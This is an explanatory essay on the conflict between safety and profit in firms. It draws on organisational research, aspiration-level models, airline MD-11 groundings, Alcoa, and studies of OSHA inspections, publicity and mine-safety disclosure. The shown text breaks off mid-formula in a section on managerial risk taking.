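# Safety and profit as conflicting goals in firms: what organisational research finds, and what it suggests for AI developers

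## What it means for a firm to have a safety goal

Airlines, chemical plants, oil companies and hospitals do work that can kill people, and most of them must also earn money or at least stay within a budget. Safety often helps them do so, because accidents are expensive. But the two goals sometimes conflict. An inspection may keep an aircraft out of service, or a doubtful pressure reading may delay drilling a well, and somebody has to choose between the precaution and the income. Organisational research, the study of how people in firms and public agencies make decisions, has examined such choices since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in long-established industries. The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete hard with one another and have made public commitments about safety, and they now face the same conflict.

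An airline clearly faces the conflict between safety and profit when a model it flies crashes at another airline. On 4 November 2025, an MD-11 freighter flown by the parcel carrier UPS lost its left engine on take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, and came down in a commercial district beside the airport. The crash killed all three people on board and twelve on the ground (*FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F*, 2026). FedEx, a competitor of UPS, flew the same model. Within days, both carriers grounded their MD-11s, more than 50 aircraft in total, on Boeing's advice (Hubenko, 2025, *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash*). The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also barred the model from flying.

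FedEx's managers chose to repair their grounded MD-11s and keep flying them rather than retire them at once. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reported that the FAA let the aircraft return once FedEx had replaced a structural component on each, that the company plans to keep them until 2032, and that the grounding could cost up to $175 million. Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported that FedEx has since ordered replacements. UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet in January 2026. The model made up about 9% of its aircraft, and writing them off cost $137 million after tax, Newsday reported.

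There is too little evidence to conclude that UPS put safety ahead of money and FedEx did not. The plane that crashed was UPS's, and Lovan (2026), in *UPS retires its fleet of MD-11 cargo aircraft*, reported that the company's chief executive described the decision as one to "accelerate our plans". And if the new component removes the danger, early retirement would have cost FedEx a great deal of money and improved safety very little.

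In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, who studied fleet changes after accidents, explain that an airline replacing an aircraft model sells at a discount and buys at a premium. Doing this for safety reasons is a hard choice because the loss is certain and appears in this year's accounts, while the benefit is a somewhat smaller chance of a crash that would probably not have happened anyway.

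### Whose goal it is

Richard Cyert and James March, whose book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) founded much of this field, saw a firm as a coalition. In their view, FedEx's pilots, mechanics, accountants, shareholders and customers each want something from the firm, and what people later call the firm's goal is the settlement they reach. "FedEx decided" is convenient shorthand, but Cyert and March thought it hid most of what goes on. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", they wrote. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons 2019) takes that passage as a starting point for studying decisions inside firms.

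The parties settle partly with money and partly with what Cyert and March called policy commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some subjects over others. In an airline, a head of maintenance might accept a smaller budget in return for a rule that no aircraft flies with an overdue inspection. That rule is then the airline's safety goal, or a large part of it. Because the rule came out of a bargain, it would probably weaken if the people who wanted it lost their influence.

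Bargaining also affects what the parties tell one another. Cyert and March expected people to slant the information they hold to sway the decision, and expected their listeners to allow for this. If executives assume that the safety department always exaggerates, they will discount its warnings even when they are accurate.

But people can disagree without being selfish. In 1934–5 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the purpose of the programme, yet they quarrelled constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, explained that they could not just compare the return on each, because nobody could measure what an extra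 dollar of either produced, and because one man saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city while the other saw it as a place where adults guided children's play. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later gave business executives the same written case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

Safety spending fits Simon's description because nobody can say exactly how much risk an additional mechanic removes. A finance director and a safety director may therefore fight over a budget even though both want the airline to be safe and solvent. Better measurement might help them, but it would help much less if two people's interests differed.

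Attention to safety also depends on a person's level in the firm. Senior airline managers buy and sell aircraft, and they know what a crash could do to the company. Greve noted in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* that people further down may not be fully aware of how their actions affect safety or be responsible for the firm's survival, and that they may make savings that slightly reduce safety when profits fall. An airline's senior managers can therefore become more cautious in the same year that its lower-level staff become less cautious.

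### Goal, constraint or slogan

Simon argued in a 1964 paper, *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, that a decision in an organisation seldom aims at one thing. People look for a course of action that satisfies a whole list of requirements, and in his view the entire list is best described as the goal. In practice, people use the word "goal" for the requirement that drives their search for options, and they use the other requirements to test the options they find.

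How managers pose a problem shows whether they are treating safety as a constraint or a goal. If an airline's planners look for the cheapest timetable in which every aircraft still gets its inspections, safety is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. They cannot go below the required level to save money, but they have no incentive to exceed it. If the planners instead look for the safest fleet they can run on a fixed budget, safety is a goal. They will keep looking for improvements, and will give some of them up when the budget shrinks.

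Profit can also be either a goal or a constraint. In Simon's account, a firm needs positive profits to survive, but they need not be the largest possible. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes profit in this account as a constraint, with other goals taking priority once the firm has reached a critical level of profit. A firm run this way has room to spend more on safety than the law requires, while a firm whose owners press for the highest possible profit has less.

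A corporate safety statement can express a constraint, a goal or a slogan, which is a declared aim that changes no decision. "Safety is our first priority" could be any of the three. A practical test is to look at what the firm does when meeting the safety standard costs it money. If the standard is a constraint, the firm pays whatever it costs or stops the work. If it is a goal, managers pay a modest cost but hesitate over a large one. If it is a slogan, they act as they would have without it.

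FedEx could not fly its MD-11s until it had replaced the component, however much the grounding cost. This was a constraint, though one imposed by the FAA. But its managers could weigh any further reduction in risk from retiring the fleet early against the cost of doing so.

The test has limits. When a standard is cheap to meet, all three cases look alike. A firm that keeps to a standard when it costs $1 million may drop it at $100 million, so an outsider can call the standard a constraint only up to the highest cost the firm has actually faced. The test also depends on why the firm made its decision. The Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (2026) reported that UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have spotted the fault before the Louisville crash. Whether UPS failed the test depends on whether anybody there weighed the cost of those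 inspections. UPS says Boeing's guidance led it not to adopt them, according to Betz (2026) in *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*. If that is right, the decision reflected what UPS knew and is little evidence of how it ranked safety and money.

A goal does not always suffer when another goal competes with it for people's time. *Multiple goal conflicts and exploratory innovation* (Ahmadi, Mom and colleagues, 2025) studied employees of a large European energy company and found that those who felt more conflict between their innovation and safety goals did more innovative work. The researchers expected conflict between innovation and revenue goals to reduce such work, but found no significant effect. The study covers only one company and examines conflict between safety and innovation rather than safety and profit, but it is a reason to check whether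 a given conflict is a trade-off before treating it as one.

### How good is good enough

A goal needs a level of performance that counts as meeting it. Simon observed that people usually settle on an aspiration level, a result they would regard as good enough, and stop searching when they find an option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Researchers extended the idea to firms, where managers compare results with the aspiration level, which is known as performance feedback. Managers have little reason to change anything when results are above the level, but they look for a remedy when results fall below it.

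The level itself moves. In the usual formula, this year's aspiration A(t) is a weighted average of last year's aspiration and last year's result P:

A(t) = w × A(t−1) + (1 − w) × P(t−1)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a high w means that managers revise their aspiration slowly. If w is 0.6 and an airline aims for a 6% return on its assets but earns 10%, its aspiration for the next year is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 7.6%. A 7% return that year would fall short, although it would have exceeded the previous year's aspiration.

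A firm misses its safety goal when it has more accidents or other mishaps than it regards as acceptable. For example, an airline might regard 4 serious incidents per 100,000 flights as acceptable but have 5 every year.

| Year | Aspiration | Result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 5.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 5.00 | 0.22 |

The shortfall shrinks to 60% of its previous size each year, even though the flights become no safer. Managers who judge safety only against their own past record will soon regard 5 as normal.

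Firms also compare their results with those of other firms. Cyert and March model the aspiration as a weighted average of the old aspiration, the firm's own last result and its peers' last result. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the peers have 3 incidents, the airline's second-year aspiration is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.1. If nothing else changes, the aspiration rises to 4.2 and stays there, so a shortfall of 0.8 remains for as long as the airline does worse than its peers. If the peers also have 5 incidents, the aspiration rises to 5 and every firm in the industry comes to accept that number.

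Much therefore depends on which peers managers compare their firm with. Moliterno and colleagues, in *Knowing Your Place* (2014), argued that managers pay attention to two levels of performance: the best in their reference group, and the minimum needed to stay in it. A mathematical model in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) suggests that people who compare themselves only with those above them tend never to be satisfied, and on average do substantially worse as a result. An executive who compares profit with that of the most profitable rival, and safety with the industry's minimum, will nearly always see profit as the problem.

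Some researchers apply the formula to the yearly change in a result instead of its level. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), the aspiration can then become negative, so managers accept a further decline after a run of declines.

Real firms fit this picture rather well for profit. Greve, reviewing the field in *Structuring the situation* (2023), counted well over 200 studies, most of which used return on assets. He also noted a gap in the research, which is that few studies document moving aspirations for other goals. Safety is one of the better-studied of these other goals. Baum and Dahlin, in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), applied aspiration levels to the accident rates of large US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. When a railroad's accident rate departed from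 its aspiration level, the railroad learned less from its own operating experience. This supports the idea that the benchmark matters for safety, but it does not establish the weights in the formula or that safety standards slide as quickly as in the table.

Whether managers can act on a shortfall depends on slack, meaning money, time or staff beyond what current operations need. A spare aircraft lets an airline ground one that may have a fault without cancelling flights, and a mechanic with a free afternoon can follow up an odd noise. Cyert and March thought slack holds a coalition together because it lets several members get what they want at once. When it runs out, the members must choose openly between their competing demands or attend to them in turn. But anyone whose job is to cut costs will see the spare aircraft as waste, and in a year without trouble the figures will seem to support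 that view.

### Four kinds of safety

"Safety" covers several kinds of harm. They differ in who suffers, who pays and how soon managers learn that something is wrong.

| Kind | Who suffers | Who pays | How often feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker safety: falls, cuts, burns | Employees and contractors | The injured worker, and the employer through compensation, insurance and lost days | Often; a large firm may have injuries to count every month |
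| Process safety: explosions, large fires, toxic releases | People on the site and often its neighbours | The firm and its insurers, then the public if the damage exceeds what they can cover | Rarely; a plant may run for decades without a major accident |
| Product safety | Customers and other users | Customers at first; the maker later, if someone traces the harm to the product | Late, and only when users report harm |
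| Harm to outsiders | People who neither work for the firm nor buy from it | The victims and the public, unless the law makes the firm pay | Irregularly; the effects of pollution can take years to appear |

One accident can belong to several rows of the table. The Louisville crash killed the crew, who were at work, and twelve people on the ground. If the plane had been a passenger airliner, customers would have died too. Preventing such crashes has most in common with process safety.

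Evidence about one kind of safety need not hold for another, and the last column gives the main reason. If a company has 10,000 workers and 200 injuries a year, and a new programme halves the injury rate, managers will see the change within twelve months. Now suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and cuts in maintenance double that chance. The probability of seeing no explosion over ten years falls from 99% to 98%. With or without the cuts, the managers will almost certainly see no explosions, and so will meet an aspiration level of zero every year.

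Firms can get more frequent feedback by counting smaller events. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, uses "incident" for any unwanted deviation from normal operation, whether or not it causes a loss, and "accident" for an incident that causes a real loss. But the events counted have to be relevant to the danger the firm is trying to prevent, since a refinery manager can learn almost nothing about corroded pipes from a drop in sprained ankles.

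The column on who pays matters just as much when comparing safety with profit. An employer bears much of the cost when a worker is injured, so preventing the injury may save it money. A firm that harms strangers may pay nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

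## Whether safety pays, and how rules change the answer

Many managers and regulators believe firms rarely have to choose between safety and profit, because safe firms also earn more. The claim is most plausible for worker safety, where the employer pays for much of the harm. If it were true in general, the two goals would conflict only when managers misjudged their own interests, and firms would need better information more than rules.

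### The case that safety pays

An injury at work costs an employer more than the injured person's medical care and wages. Production may stop, somebody has to train a replacement, and damaged equipment needs repair. The economist David Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a committee of the US Congress that 56% of business executives surveyed by the insurer Liberty Mutual put these indirect costs at $2 to $5 for every $1 of direct cost.

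Michaels (2024), in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*, goes further and calls worker safety and operational excellence inseparable. David Michaels ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, from 2009 to 2017. One of his examples is a Massachusetts factory that makes games for Hasbro. Most US toy companies had moved production abroad, mainly to Asia, to save on labour. The Massachusetts factory stayed, despite its unionised workforce and high wages, taxes and energy prices. Its managers and workers look for hazards together under a voluntary OSHA programme, which Michaels credits with making the plant far more productive. Hasbro executives told him the programme was a key reason for staying.

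The best-known example is Alcoa, the American aluminium producer. Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987 and set a target of zero injuries at every site. According to EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013), he told managers at a plant in Tennessee that Alcoa would no longer budget for safety. They were to fix any hazard at once, and he would work out how to pay for it. He also gave the plant's workers his home telephone number, and a few weeks later one of them rang late at night to say a conveyor had broken and people were carrying 600-pound ingots by hand. O'Neill telephoned the plant manager, who reported at about four in the morning that the conveyor was working. O'Neill was treating safety as a constraint, and he called an injury-free workplace "a precondition – not a priority".

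Michaels explains that eliminating injuries could have made Alcoa money because it required managers to understand the manufacturing process and control it tightly, which also reduces waste and produces better metal. EHS Today reported that during O'Neill's 13 years at Alcoa, the rate of injuries causing lost workdays fell from 1.86 to 0.23, and the company's market value rose from $3 billion to $27.5 billion.

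But Alcoa had other reasons to prosper. *Aluminum Industry*, a 1990 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, records that aluminium prices ranged from $0.47 to $0.76 a pound between 1980 and 1987 and reached $1.10 in 1988, O'Neill's first full year. When Russian exports pushed prices down again in the early 1990s, O'Neill led a lobbying campaign for an international agreement to limit production. Andrew Marshall reported from Brussels in January 1994 that the producer countries had reached a deal. *Looks Like a Conflict of Interest*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece critical of O'Neill, put Alcoa's resulting profit at hundreds of millions of dollars. US share prices generally also rose several-fold between 1986 and 2000.

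Alcoa's injury rate was already below the national average before it fell by 90%, the Harvard Gazette (2002) reported. Its record is good evidence that a large manufacturer can prevent most of its injuries and still do very well. It is unclear how much safety contributed to Alcoa's financial success, and people might tell the story less often if aluminium prices had stayed low.

Michaels also describes DuPont, a chemical company so well regarded for safety that it sold advice on the subject. Investors pressed it to cut costs, its safety programme deteriorated, and a leak of more than 20,000 pounds of toxic gas at a Texas plant killed four workers. Michaels offers this as a warning to other firms. Yet OSHA fined DuPont only $273,000, which he calls high for OSHA but not for DuPont. The company also faced extra inspections and presumably lost production and paid lawyers, but a manager who compared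 only the fine with the savings would have seen little reason to spend more on safety.

### Injuries and survival in Oregon

Examples chosen by an advocate cannot show what usually happens. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), by Mark Pagell and six colleagues, is the largest test of the claim. The researchers followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon between 1989 and 2014 to see which stayed in operation, whether or not they changed owners. John Gray, one of the researchers, recalled in Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* that most of the team had expected safe employers to last longer because they would attract and keep better staff.

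Instead, they found that organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. They measured safety using disabling claims, in which a worker misses at least three days or is likely to have a permanent disability. Such injuries are harder for employers to hide than minor ones. They also used the cost of the claims, which rises with both the number of injuries and their severity. They controlled for industry, calendar time, turnover, growth and output per worker, although they could measure some of these only indirectly.

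The link between claims and survival depended heavily on an organisation's size and age. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, claims were associated with better survival until they cost just over $9 million in a single quarter, a level hardly any employer would ever reach. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claim costs were more likely to harm the survival of young, small or fast-growing organisations.

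The reason is not clear from the data. Rosbach's *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* reports the researchers' view that preventing all harm to workers costs an employer more than allowing some of it. That would help explain why the result differs by firm size. If one person in a firm of 20 is badly hurt, the firm loses 5% of its workforce and perhaps the only employee who knows a particular machine. A firm of 500 loses 0.2% and can move someone else into the job, and it saves on prevention for all 500 people. Older firms also tend to have reserves and steady customers to help them through an expensive claim.

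Luck is one of the other possible explanations. A claim shows that somebody got hurt, not how much the employer spent on prevention. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of a disabling injury in a year. A firm of 20 then has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of a year with no claims, even if its managers do nothing about safety. A firm of 500 would almost never have such a year. Researchers therefore have to carefully separate the effect of claims from the effect of size, since large firms also survive longer for reasons unrelated to safety.

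Busy firms may also have more injuries because they are busy. Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety*, cite earlier research on US manufacturers in which a 1% rise in capacity use went with 0.69% more injuries. A factory with a full order book runs its machines harder, so it is likely to have both more injuries and a better chance of surviving than one that is losing customers. Controls for growth and output per worker should remove part of this difference, but they are only proxies for how busy a firm is and may miss the rest.

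Some employers with no claims may not have reported their injuries. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* describes a pattern in US injury records that is consistent with systematic under-reporting by new firms. New firms often fail, so the group with no claims could include many unsafe firms that were unlikely to last. Using disabling claims as the measure reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

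These doubts make the Oregon result weak evidence that an individual firm would survive longer if it neglected its workers' safety, but it is much stronger evidence against the general claim that safety pays. If safe employers usually had a clear advantage, it should have appeared in 25 years of records from a whole state, yet among large employers the less safe ones tended to survive longer.

### Managing safety and production together

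Pagell had earlier found that safety and efficiency went together in some factories. Pagell, Klassen and colleagues (2015), in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements*, combined a survey of 198 manufacturing firms with official safety records. In plants that managed safety and production through one joint system, good results on one did not come with worse results on the other. The researchers argue that the conflict arises when a firm leaves safety to a separate, less powerful department.

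For example, a factory's managers may want to speed up a packing line. In a joint system, the people responsible for safety help redesign the line, and may notice that an awkward reach that strains workers' backs also slows them down. If safety belongs to a separate department, its staff may first see the line after the engineers have installed it. By then, any change they ask for will cost money and interrupt production, so the two goals conflict. O'Neill's methods at Alcoa resembled the joint system, since each plant had to report an injury within 24 hours, along with its root cause and the correction.

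The survey cannot establish that joint management produced the good results, because capable managers might set up such a system and also run a safe, efficient plant for other reasons. It also does not contradict the Oregon study. According to Fisher College of Business' summary, firms that are both safe and competitive do exist, but the Oregon data show that they are not the norm.

Money in reserve also seems to help. Wiengarten and colleagues examined 3,945 listed US firms and found that cutting operational slack, such as spare stock, harmed workers, and that the harm was smaller in firms with more financial slack. A firm with funds available can pay for training or a safety specialist when it speeds up production, which a firm that cuts spare capacity because it is short of money probably can't do.

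### When the firm does not pay for the accident

Even a perfectly informed and well-run firm can have a financial reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year (1% × $1 billion), so society gains a net $5 million a year. But if the firm would bear only $200 million of the damage, and the rest would fall on neighbours, other businesses and the public, the precaution saves the firm only $2 million a year (1% × $200 million). The firm therefore loses $3 million a year by taking it.

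In general, a precaution that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp is worth taking for society if c is less than Δp × L, where L is the total loss. It is worth it to the firm only if c is less than Δp × F, where F is the part of the loss the firm would pay. In this example, a firm that cares only about money will reject every precaution that costs between $2 million and $10 million, even though each would benefit society.

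| Part of the $1 billion loss that the firm would pay | Expected yearly saving to the firm | Gain or loss after the $5 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | −$4.5 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | −$3 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | +$5 million |

Even careful, well-informed managers could reject the precaution, because the firm would expect to lose money on it. Real managers also do not know whether the chance of a disaster is 2% or 1%, which makes it easier to believe that the precaution would achieve nothing.

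Bankruptcy can let a firm avoid paying for all the harm it causes. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. If the company owns $50 million of assets and causes $1 billion of damage, its victims can win in court and still not collect most of the money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The American Economic Association explains that it can make a risky bet attractive to a firm, because the firm keeps the profit if the bet succeeds and avoids paying for much of the damage if it fails.

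Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. To break even, an insurer covering the full $1 billion would need to charge about $20 million a year (2% × $1 billion) without the precaution and $10 million with it. If the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and lowers the premium accordingly, the firm saves $10 million by spending $5 million. If the insurer cannot check, it will charge the same either way and the incentive disappears.

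A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover, and insurers set the price partly by each driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then produced less and had substantially better environmental results. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some small drillers had apparently been profitable partly because others paid for the damage they caused.

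Insurance or a deposit has to be large enough to cover the harm. Operators on US federal land must post a bond, which pays to clean up their wells if they don't. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) gives an average clean-up cost of $71,000 a well, and a minimum bond of $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. At that cost, the minimum covers about seven wells. The government can demand more in some circumstances, but an operator with 50 wells and the minimum bond could go bankrupt and leave the public to clean up more than 40 of them. Congress recently provided $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells.

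Insurance is easier to arrange for everyday injuries than for refinery explosions, because insurers see enough injuries to judge which employers are dangerous but have far less data on explosions. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of the lost wages, and employers can lower their premiums by improving their safety records. The Mercatus Center cites an estimate that this system reduces workplace deaths by 22%. The link between pressure to meet earnings forecasts and injuries is weaker in states where injuries raise compensation costs more, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*.

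### What inspections do

Regulators can also inspect workplaces for hazards before anyone gets hurt. It is difficult to measure whether inspections reduce injuries, because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces have high injury rates that the inspectors did not cause, and their rates tend to fall afterwards whether or not an inspector visits, because an unusually bad year is seldom followed by another.

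Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency assigned at random to firms in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 firms chosen for inspection with 409 similar firms that were not chosen. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

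Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their compensation claims fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. Levine found no sign that inspections led to fewer jobs or lower sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Sales rose by an estimated 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. An inspection could therefore have reduced a typical firm's sales by several per cent without the researchers detecting it.

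Levine also estimated what employers and their insurers saved. Compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26% cut saves about $6,566 a year, or $32,829 over five years. Adding $2 to $5 of indirect costs for each dollar of compensation raises the savings to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. This estimate does not show that the improvements paid for themselves, because the multiplier comes from executives' opinions and Levine did not subtract what the firms spent on fixing hazards. If the improvements did pay for themselves, these firms had been passing up a good investment, perhaps because they did not know about the hazards.

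A U.S. Department of Labor review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rated the paper's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen the firms at random, but the researchers did not know which list it had drawn them from, so they had to build their own comparison group, as in a study without randomisation. The reviewers still accepted that the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, because the inspected and comparison firms had shown similar trends beforehand.

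The same three researchers then studied 13,251 workplaces in a much larger federal programme, in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reported that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, and that an actual inspection reduced them by 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, so OSHA spent roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent.

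The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period accounts for some of the increase. Another likely reason is that the 4% figure did not account for OSHA later inspecting 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. The researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

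Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, tested the same federal programme by another method. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rates exceeded a cutoff, so those just above and just below it were nearly alike, except that more of those above were inspected. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Li and Singleton divided the drop in injuries at the cutoff by that increase to find the effect of one inspection. They estimated that an inspection reduced injuries leading to days off, lighter duties or a change of job by about 1.8 cases per 100 full-time workers, or 20%.

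This large effect appeared only in the first calendar year after the inspection period and mainly in manufacturing. Li and Singleton found no effect on other measures of injury. An earlier team applied the same method to data collected in 2007 and found no significant effect, and Li and Singleton got the same result when they used that year alone. Several studies from the 1970s to the 1990s also found little or no effect, though they had weaker designs.

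These studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, probably fewer than 10% on average, but there is real disagreement about how long the benefit lasts. Government inspectors did the checking in every case, so the results may not apply where a regulator delegates part of that work to the company's own employees, as the FAA has done at Boeing.

### Publicity and disclosure

In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts regulated 8 million workplaces and carried out 75,000 inspections. Starting in 2009, OSHA tried to influence workplaces it did not inspect by sending a press release to local newspapers and trade journals whenever it imposed a large penalty, which in most regions meant $40,000 or more.

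Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that threshold to measure the effect of the publicity. An employer with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first got a press release, so Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each. Within 5 kilometres, workplaces in the same sector had 73% fewer violations if the neighbour's penalty had been just high enough for a press release. The effect weakened with distance but continued up to 50 kilometres away, according to the Sanford School of Public Policy, and serious injuries fell as well. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), had put the number at 40 or more, so the comparison depends heavily on the method, though even the lower figure is impressive.

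The draft also has evidence on why employers responded. Compliance improved only in places where unions were strong, whether or not the particular workplace had a union. Workers there could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and employers seem to have acted to avoid that. Customers may matter too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after a press release about the manufacturer's violations. The policy may work less well today because, as the American Economic Association points out, unions have lost power and many local newspapers are struggling. Johnson did not measure what the improvements cost the employers.

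Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, studied publicity aimed at investors. In April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners listed with the US financial regulator to include their safety violations in their financial reports. This information was already public on the mine safety agency's website, but few people visited the site, which ranked 54,506th in the country by traffic.

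*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a 2016 working paper, compares how safety changed at mines with listed owners and at other mines, which the law did not affect. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines with listed owners, relative to the others. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

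Public anger after the accident might have pushed listed companies to improve even without the new law. To check, the researchers looked at a 2006 safety law for all mines, which Congress passed after accidents killed 14 workers. Mines with listed owners responded to it no differently from other mines. The two groups also followed similar trends in the decade before 2010. These findings make the financial reports the most likely cause, although with only one earlier episode to compare, listed companies may still have reacted more strongly to public anger in 2010.

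These improvements cost the mine owners money. Coal mines with listed owners produced less per hour of work after the change, which the researchers equate to extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. For a company that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit, that is almost a fifth of the profit. A cost of this size would have been too small to show up in the Californian sales figures, so the finding of no detectable harm there does not rule out a real cost. The mine owners had all the safety information before 2010 but did not spend the money until their investors could easily see that information too.

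Congress had acted because of a disaster, but Christensen and colleagues could measure only violations and ordinary injuries. The United States had five mine disasters between 2000 and 2014, far too few to tell whether the new reports have prevented another.

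## Which goal wins when results fall short

Most people would probably expect a profitable airline to take more care than a struggling one. Safety costs money, so a firm can spend more on it in a good year and may have to postpone some of that spending in a bad one. Vibha Gaba called this the intuitive theory when explaining the research to INSEAD.

Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, predicted the opposite for the expensive decision of whether to replace an aircraft model after an accident. They argued that managers whose results are poor enough to make them fear for the firm's survival respond most strongly to the goal they think survival depends on. In an airline, they thought, that goal is safety. A struggling airline should therefore be quicker than a profitable one to replace a model with a bad safety record.

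Cyert and March's view of the firm as a coalition can explain why a goal gains priority when the people who care about it gain influence. But Gaba and Greve thought that bargaining theories could not accurately predict what a firm with conflicting goals would do, so they started from performance feedback theory and added research on how managers' willingness to take risks changes.

### From a missed target to fear of failure

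Managers who miss an aspiration level look for a remedy, but we cannot predict from performance feedback alone how bold a remedy they will choose. They might gamble because a cautious plan would leave them short of the target, or they might be frightened into avoiding anything that could make matters worse.

When results fall short, managers seem to take or avoid risks depending on what they could lose. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe, and reported in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) that 71% preferred to take risks when returns were below target and no possible loss was ruinous. The size of the amounts made little difference, nor did whether the decision was personal or managerial. The researchers then gave 75 of the managers choices that included a ruinous loss, and 48 of them (64%) switched to avoiding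 risk.

James March and Zur Shapira explained this kind of switch by what managers pay attention to. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that executives concentrate on critical performance targets and seldom follow decision theory's method of weighing each option's average outcome against the spread of its possible outcomes. Their 1992 model has two reference points, the aspiration level and a survival point at which the firm's resources run out. In the model, the risk a manager takes depends on how far the firm is from whichever point the manager has in mind.

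In its simplest form, the idea looks like this:

Attention on the target: risk taken = k × |R − A|

Attention on survival: risk taken = k × (R − S)

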